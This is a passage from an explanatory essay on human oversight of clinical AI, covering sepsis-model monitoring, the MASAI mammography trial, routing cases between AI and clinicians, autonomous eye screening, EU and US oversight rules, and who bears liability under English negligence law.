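Calibration is how closely the risks a model gives match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk develop sepsis. Epic's score isn't a probability (a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk), so each hospital has to work out what a given score means. In Boston, the average gap between scores and observed rates was five to seven percentage points, depending on the definition, which is large given that at most 2.9% of the patients had sepsis.

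To count missed cases, the hospital has to start with everyone who had sepsis and check whether the model had raised an alert for each of them. This count still omits the worst failures, in which both the model and the doctors missed the sepsis, because a patient whose doctors never ordered cultures or antibiotics won't meet the definition of sepsis. To look for these cases, the hospital could have clinicians review the records of patients who had no alert, either a random sample or everyone who died.

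Overrides are as hard to interpret here as they were for the intensive care doses. At Michigan, with the second model at the 60% setting, doctors could have correctly dismissed the alerts for 87% of flagged patients. If the dismissal rate then rose to 95%, the model might have got worse, or tired doctors might have begun to dismiss everything. The only way to tell would be to check the patients' later records.

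#### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a model used to catch 60% of sepsis cases and, after a change in the laboratory's software, catches 50%. Let s₁ be the old sensitivity (the share of cases caught) and s₂ the new one. The number of sepsis cases the hospital needs from before the change, and again from after it, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 cases in each period. The factor of 7.85 is for an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 3.3% of visits involved sepsis, so 385 cases would take nearly 12,000 visits per period.

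Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months of the study, and at that rate could collect 385 in about five weeks. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need more than three years. A doctor who treated 20 patients with sepsis a year would need careful notes from 19 years before the change and another 19 years after it. Detecting a fall of five points instead of ten would take about 1,530 cases in each period, four times as many.

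Small hospitals could pool their data, but the same score can mean different things in different places, so a decline at one hospital might disappear in the average. They could also watch for changes that show up sooner, such as a sudden drop in the number of alerts or a laboratory value that has stopped reaching the model. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline over five and a half months, but they had more than 200 sepsis cases a week.

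### One radiologist or two

Counting can also show whether it is safe to divide the work differently. Breast screening was a natural place to try this. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently and bring in others if they disagree, even though most mammograms show no cancer and many programmes are short of radiologists.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which ran in Sweden's national programme, used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms with a low or intermediate score went to one reader and those with a high score to two. The radiologists first looked at the images on their own, then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

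The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. Sánchez gives these results:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading. If everyone in the comparison group had exactly two readings, then nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had only one.

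An interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Even that many women weren't quite enough to show that the AI group was finding more cancers, so no radiologist could have learned it from a day of reading scans.

#### Cancers that appear between rounds

The second row of the table, interval cancers, is the trial's closest measure of missed cases. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screening but before the next appointment. Some grew after the screening, and others were already visible on the mammogram. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key indicator of a programme's quality.

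MASAI tested whether the new system was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the old one by more than a limit the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the test. That range includes both a reduction of about a third and an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial makes it unlikely that giving most women one reader instead of two led to many more interval cancers, but it does not show that AI reduced them by 12%.

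### What the Swedish trial left unmeasured

MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have troubled the woman) or deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers is good only if enough of them would have caused harm.

The figures in the table show why this is still open. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. If the two groups started with similar numbers of cancers, as they should after random assignment, about 1.2 per 1,000 remain to be explained. Without AI, some of these would probably have been found at the next screening or later, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis, but others might never have been found. Comparing the number of cancers found in each group at the next round would help to distinguish these possibilities.

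An expert panel takes the more hopeful view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). It says the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than non-invasive ones, but a slow, harmless tumour would also be small and not have spread.

The trial also doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, including how many visible cancers they caught in mammograms it had given low scores. The single radiologist who read such a mammogram was in much the same position as the NHS readers who overlooked unmarked cancers in a simulation. The trial's results are for the software, readers and routing combined. Together they found more cancers than two unaided readers did, which matters more to a patient than how often radiologists corrected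 the AI.

The number of AI misses that the readers in Sweden caught is missing, though, and it matters to a hospital that wants to copy the arrangement. If they caught many, another programme with more hurried readers or a less accurate AI might do much worse. To find out, that programme would have to track its own interval cancers, which can take until the next screening round to appear.

Other programmes can use AI without letting it influence the initial readings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a separate study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. A high AI score sent the images to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. It protects the radiologists' independent judgement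 until the discussion, but they still have to do all the initial readings.

### Sending each case to the AI, a clinician or both

MASAI is one example of an approach in which software routes each case according to how likely an error is. A hospital could let the AI decide alone, have a clinician decide without it, or have a clinician decide after seeing the AI's output. For cases with a given score, it would choose the option with the lowest expected harm. To calculate this, it would multiply the chance of each kind of error by the damage that error does, sum the results, and add the cost of the clinician's time.

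The break-even calculation from the first section can supply the chances. As before, p is the AI's error rate, u is the clinician's unaided accuracy, and a and b are the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If all errors do equal damage and time costs nothing, the rule is to choose the largest of

- 1 − p (AI alone)
- u (clinician alone)
- (1 − p)a + pb (clinician with AI)

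with each quantity measured separately for cases at that score.

In an invented example, an AI sorts 1,000 cases by how confident it is. It is wrong in 1% of high-confidence cases, 15% of medium-confidence cases and 50% of low-confidence cases. Clinicians working alone are right in 80% of cases. Clinicians working with the AI are right in 95% of cases when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. The table gives the number of correct answers.

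| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | **594** | 480 | 567 |
| Middling | 200 | 170 | 160 | **175** |
| Low | 200 | 100 | **160** | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 864 | 800 | 882 |

If the hospital has to handle all cases the same way, its best option is to have clinicians use the AI, which gets 882 cases right. If it can choose the best option for each row, it gets 929 right, and clinicians handle only 400 cases. In the bottom row, the hospital gets more cases right by hiding the AI's answer from clinicians, because a low-confidence answer misleads them more than it helps.

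The example overstates the benefit of routing by assuming that clinicians do equally well in every group, when cases that are hard for the AI will often be hard for people too. Like the break-even calculation, it also counts all errors equally. A hospital especially worried about missed cancers would send more cases to clinicians than the table suggests.

#### Confident errors

The main danger is in the top row, where no clinician checks the 600 confident answers and six of them are wrong. That count is right only if the 1% error rate is accurate. If the rate were 6%, there would be 36 errors, and the hospital wouldn't notice because it has stopped checking these cases.

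Under the rule above, AI alone would still be the best choice in that row until its error rate passed 10%. So a hospital could follow the rule correctly, on average, and still badly misjudge how many patients it was harming.

Such errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. The biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's experiment gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A routing system that treated high scores as certain would not send those patients to the doctors who might have noticed the error. Using a threshold from another hospital could cause similar trouble, because the Epic score needed to catch the same share of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals.

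One precaution is to send a random sample of the cases the AI was confident about to clinicians who don't see its answer. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This works only if the clinicians are reliable and errors aren't extremely rare. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer to find, so 300 low-risk mammograms might not include a single cancer. The programme would then have to rely on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. More cautiously, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial.

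### Eye screening with no specialist check

Screening has gone further for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can lead to blindness. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software analysed images of the eye and gave the result without a specialist reading them at the time. It correctly identified 87.2% of the people with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed in advance with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

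Suppose such a system screens 1,000 people, and 200 of them have the disease (an invented figure). It flags 174 of the 200, misses 26, and wrongly flags 74 healthy people. If everyone with a positive result sees an eye specialist, the specialist can correct the 74 false alarms. The 26 missed patients go home with the 726 who were correctly cleared, and nobody has a reason to look again until their next screening.

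Here nobody asks a clinician to catch the AI's errors, so automation bias at the point of care isn't a concern. The case for using the system depends on the error rate measured in the trial, and on whether that rate holds for the cameras and patients at each new clinic. Brady and colleagues argue that autonomous systems carry higher risks and need correspondingly more monitoring. A clinic could have specialists reread a random sample of the negative results. In this example about 3.5% of negative results would be wrong, so a sample of 300 should contain around ten missed patients, enough to show whether the miss rate was roughly what the trial found or several times higher.

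The missed cases should also be compared with what would happen without the software. A specialist who examined all 1,000 people might well miss fewer than 26. But if half of the 1,000 would never have got an appointment, about 100 people with the disease would have gone unexamined, and the software would have found most of them.

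## Who is responsible for an error the clinician could not see

The eye-screening software gives results without a clinician's approval, which is still unusual. According to Toro-Tobon, the FDA, the European Union (EU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. If a clinician approves a wrong output and a patient is harmed, someone has to decide whether the clinician should have caught the error. Oversight rules set out who must be able to check the AI. Who pays compensation depends mostly on negligence law, which developed long before these tools existed.

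### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as happens with most diagnostic AI. An LLM that a doctor uses to tidy up notes may not be a medical device, in which case this rule doesn't make it high-risk.

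According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must enable the person overseeing the system to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. That person must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans. If the image is poor or the result doesn't fit the scan, the user should be able to override the software, send the case to a radiologist and record the reason.

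Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias and only partly helped Skitka's students. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the Act's awareness duty will be to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does too little about the design and working conditions that help cause the bias. For example, a developer could put a warning in the manual, but a hospital could still give doctors too many cases an hour for them to heed it.

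*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that the Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't regulate clinicians directly, but a clinician whom the hospital assigns to this job then answers for a system that others designed, bought and configured.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Parliament says the delay will allow time for the necessary standards and support measures. Until then, hospitals work under EU medical device law, which does not specifically require human oversight. Some tools will stay outside the new rules for longer. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, mentions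 a grace period for existing systems. In general, the Act applies to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly.

EU data protection law gives patients some protection by restricting important decisions based solely on automated processing. A doctor's signature may not exempt a decision from this restriction. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that formal human involvement may not count if the clinician routinely defers to the AI.

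### A test of whether clinicians can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can be a reason to leave the software unregulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. One of the law's conditions, which the FDA applies in its guidance on decision support, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

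A prescribing tool that cites a guideline and the patient's kidney function could pass, because a doctor can look up both. A risk score that combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can retrace should fail. But the test covers only what the software allows clinicians to review, not how often they review it. Radiologists shown five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, each with a justification, still tended to follow the first one when it was wrong. Software that passes the test because of its explanations is also exempt from the regulator's own check, so patients depend even more on a review that may not happen.

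W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that the FDA, for the devices it does regulate, has been shifting towards monitoring after release and controls on later changes. Monitoring after release is most likely to reveal errors that are visible only across many patients.

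The WHO can advise governments but can't bind them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists its principles for healthcare AI as human autonomy, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and safety. These principles support keeping a person in charge, but they are too general for a hospital to work out from them how long a doctor needs to check a draft.

### Following wrong advice

Berz examines a doctor's liability under English law for following an AI and for overriding it. She covers tools that analyse patient data but not generative ones, so her conclusions may not apply to messages and notes drafted by AI.

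The basic test comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraint. He lost his claim because a responsible body of doctors accepted that way of giving the treatment. *Bolitho* (1997) added that an accepted practice must have a logical basis. Judges increasingly look to clinical guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why.

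None of these cases involved AI, so any account of how they apply to it is a prediction. Suppose a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, and the reassured doctor orders no more tests. Berz thinks the doctor would start from a fairly strong position if NICE had recommended the tool. The defence would be weaker if the doctor had used the tool outside its intended purpose or for a type of patient it had not been validated for, or had ignored other evidence of a tumour.

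She also suggests that a doctor may be liable for failing to investigate when a heatmap contradicts the AI's prediction. This could be harsh, because the heatmap might make the doctor easier to sue without doing much to help them catch the error. In Jabbour's trial, heatmaps that exposed the model's bias did little to protect clinicians from its errors.

Experiments with planted errors could become evidence in such cases. If most doctors miss an error, as they did in Biro's simulation of patient messages, a defence lawyer could argue that an ordinarily competent doctor would have missed it too. The patient's lawyer could answer that a common failing is not an accepted practice, and that nobody could logically defend sending a reply without checking it. The patient's argument seems stronger for a misspelt medicine on the screen, and the defence's for an interpreter's mistake the doctor had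 no way to notice.

### Overriding right advice

According to Berz, doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow an AI's recommendations. But courts have been willing to question a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology where even a small chance of serious harm made that failure illogical. She quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than doctors.

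Berz disagrees that better average accuracy is enough. An AI may be more accurate than the average doctor but not more accurate than the doctor in the case. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the average doctor in 80%, a specialist who is right in 93% has good reason to trust her own judgement. Even this comparison covers many patients, but a court has to decide about one. English judges have long been reluctant to treat statistics about a population as proof of what happened to an individual.

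Instead, she proposes that a doctor should be liable for overriding a tool only if it was lawful to use, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Once a tool meets these conditions, general unease would not excuse ignoring it. To override it, the endocrinologist who judged a thyroid nodule to be a cyst would need a reason specific to that patient or based on a known weakness of the tool.

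The condition about understanding protects doctors from having to follow advice from a black box, but explanations have increased clinicians' confidence more reliably than their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A doctor could have a readable explanation and still have no good way of knowing that they should defer to the AI in that case.

#### Keeping the record

If a doctor's decision to follow or override the AI is later disputed, the outcome will depend heavily on what the hospital recorded. English courts have dealt with missing evidence in other settings. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments, so the court judged the worker's evidence more generously. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

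Berz expects courts to extend this reasoning to AI, particularly once the AI Act obliges EU hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. She wants records to show why a doctor accepted or rejected an output. That would be fairer than requiring a form only when the doctor disagrees. It would also rule out deleting the AI's result to relieve the pressure to agree. Deleting results seemed to reduce false positives slightly among Bernstein's radiologists.

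The company that sells the AI often designs the record too. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) uses an economic model to compare liability rules and warns of "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape the record on which their future liability depends. For example, a compulsory box marked "I have reviewed this output" would give the developer evidence against the doctor without helping the doctor.

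### Why the claim falls on the clinician

A patient harmed by an AI error could in principle sue the developer. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why suing over the clinician's negligence is easier in England. A product liability claim against the developer requires the patient to find and prove a defect in a complex system, which takes expensive expert evidence. The law dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A claim based on the clinician's negligence needs less evidence, and the employer has the money to pay.

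The employer usually pays, because vicarious liability makes it answerable for an employee's negligence. But the court must first find that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can try to recover a share from the developer, though the developer's contract may exclude this. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, which absorbs a machine's unwanted heat. They also describe crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance system gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver, who was legally in charge, no time to react.

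The comparison with Tesla overstates the problem in some clinical settings. A doctor choosing a sepsis dose usually has more than a second to decide, and Imperial's doctors stopped most of the extreme doses. The comparison fits better where the doctor has only seconds per draft or no evidence of the error. Lawton and colleagues have no count of cases in which a clinician was held liable for an AI's mistake, so the liability sink is a risk they infer from existing law.

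In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued that assistive AI places an almost "superhuman" burden on physicians, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* reports. Health organisations expect doctors to make fewer mistakes because they have AI, and also to know when the AI is wrong. Myers and his co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw the physician as more liable than the hospital, the AI vendor or the regulator. These opinions don't show how courts will rule, but a doctor who expects to be blamed may still practise defensively.

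Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to track where an AI does well or badly and share the results with doctors. That seems more useful than telling doctors to be careful, because a doctor can't collect those results alone.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the AI predict outcomes instead of recommending a treatment. A diabetes system, for example, could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment rather than recommend insulin, and the doctor and patient would then decide together. Doctors might reasonably accept liability for decisions they had made themselves. However, their decisions may not be better, since less prescriptive advice led to worse choices in Sivaraman's sepsis experiment.

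### Whether clinician review is worth keeping

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the *BMJ* that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They think this approach relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also detect and correct errors in complex systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises, and call this kind of oversight symbolic. They add that a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and that clinicians in many poorer countries have far too many patients for continuous review to be realistic.

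"Symbolic" is too strong as a general description. Most of the emergency doctors in Seoul deleted the invented splint, and the neuroradiologists in Munich ignored the false marks. Clinicians may also have information that the AI never had. For example, a patient's records may support starting insulin, but she tells the clinician that she can't manage injections. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight of AI necessary.

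*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, calls an effective human in the loop the best way to protect patients, limit liability and strengthen doctors' reasoning. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* says a clinician should validate all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that could support both positions. Groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors. This benefit probably depends on people reaching their own diagnoses, because a doctor who starts from the AI's answer is more likely to share its errors.

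The critics' best reply is that a check can be worth having and still be too weak to make a tool safe. If 30 of every 1,000 drafts were dangerous, doctors with the miss rate in Biro's simulation would let about 20 through. Review would spare about ten patients, but a developer would be wrong to say it made the tool safe. The objection in the *BMJ* is to treating clinicians as a failsafe, which is compatible with keeping them involved. Requiring clinicians to take *full* responsibility is harder to defend, because it includes errors they could not see.

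The Society of General Internal Medicine, which represents US internists, objects to expecting doctors to catch AI errors. In the society's position statement on generative AI, *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) say nobody should assume that doctors will recognise an AI's failures or agree to supervise it. They compare a doctor planning care to an airline pilot, who shouldn't have to question the accuracy of GPS when making a flight plan.

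The goal is attractive, but GPS solves a problem with one right answer, and engineers can test it against known positions. Doctors still disagree about the best treatment for sepsis. The society would presumably reply that this is a reason to hold developers to higher standards. Crowe and colleagues ask for obvious and intuitive ways to verify an output, which implies that they expect doctors to keep checking for now. A tool that became nearly as reliable as GPS would also leave doctors badly prepared for its rare failures, so it would need some other safeguard.

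A few writers want to remove the clinician from some decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel expect AI alone to outperform both doctors and doctors using AI. Two of the three, a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, may have a financial interest in that outcome. Doctors have an interest too, and 99% of those in a survey EMARKETER cites want the final say. Neither the forecast nor the survey is evidence about safety. The diagnostic trials give the three writers some support, but only on written cases.

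### Four conditions in a primary care clinic

In a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* article described in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose four conditions for clinician review to work. The clinician needs knowledge of the AI system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

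In a hypothetical clinic with five primary care doctors, an LLM drafts replies to patients' messages. A parent writes that a child has been vomiting and is very thirsty. The draft gives sensible advice about stomach viruses, but the child has diabetic ketoacidosis. To meet the four conditions, the developer and the clinic would have to supply roughly the following.

| Condition | Developer | Clinic |
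|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Which parts of the record the LLM reads, how current its medical information is, and its known kinds of error | Results from checking a sample of its own drafts |
| Time | A screen that shows the patient's message and relevant results beside the draft | Paid time for messages, based on how long a full check takes |
| Authority | A setting that turns off drafts for chosen types of message | A rule that doctors may reject any draft, and no targets for using them |
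| Ability to intervene | A way to report faults and reverse a bad update | Someone who can suspend the tool, and a way to reach patients who received wrong advice |

Time to check drafts would probably be the most expensive thing for a clinic to provide. Crowe and colleagues cite a study in which primary care doctors at one academic centre received 8,000 to 15,000 inbox messages a year. If half of those messages came with a draft, a full check took two minutes, and a doctor worked 220 days a year, checking would take each doctor 36 to 68 minutes a day. A clinic that bought the tool to save time may not want to provide that time.

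The clinic could reduce the cost of checking by doing less of it where little can go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand. The clinic could send replies about opening hours without a doctor's review and have doctors write the replies to any message about a new symptom themselves. The child's message would then reach a doctor without a draft suggesting a stomach virus.

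A doctor may be allowed to reject any draft, but she has less authority than the rule suggests if her manager asks every month why she is slower than her colleagues. The two junior doctors who gave in to the nurse in the Imperial simulation did so despite having full authority to stop the dose. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews an AI-mediated decision, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse it. In this clinic, that would mean naming the doctor responsible for each message and the person to call about a suspected fault.

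A doctor can intervene in one reply by deleting the draft, but intervening in a fault that affects every reply is much harder. If an update made the LLM overlook thirst and weight loss, the doctor who noticed would need somebody who could switch off drafting that afternoon, find the replies already sent and contact the patients. The doctors would also have to answer all the messages themselves, which may be difficult if the clinic has cut the time allotted for doing so.

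A clinic of five doctors can't do all of this alone. Berz notes that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. A larger organisation could pool audits, negotiate with the developer and check whether the review works. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how staff respond to incorrect AI advice and to deliberately withheld recommendations. If most of the clinic's doctors missed the ketoacidosis in such a test, the organisation would know before launch that it needed another safeguard.

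#### When all four conditions are met

A doctor could have everything listed in the table and still miss the child's ketoacidosis. Knowing how the LLM works doesn't make a doctor think of diabetes, and ten minutes to review the draft may not help if the parent never mentioned the thirst. The conditions give a competent person a fair chance to act on a doubt, but for some errors nothing the doctor can see raises one.

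This suggests assigning responsibility for an error to whoever could have found it. Doctors could reasonably be held responsible for a misspelt medicine if they had enough time to read the draft. The developer knows how current the LLM's vaccination advice is, and should be responsible for failing to disclose that it is out of date. Only the clinic, or the organisation that audits for it, could discover that one draft in 30 overlooks an emergency. Berz likewise says that when many parties shape a system, the focus should be on who controlled the risk and who was best placed to monitor and reduce it.

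English negligence law doesn't yet sort claims in this way, and the patient would still have to prove that somebody was at fault. For errors that no one could reasonably have found, Berz raises the possibility of no-fault compensation in defined areas of care, which would probably need legislation. The family would then receive payment without showing that the doctor should have seen the error.
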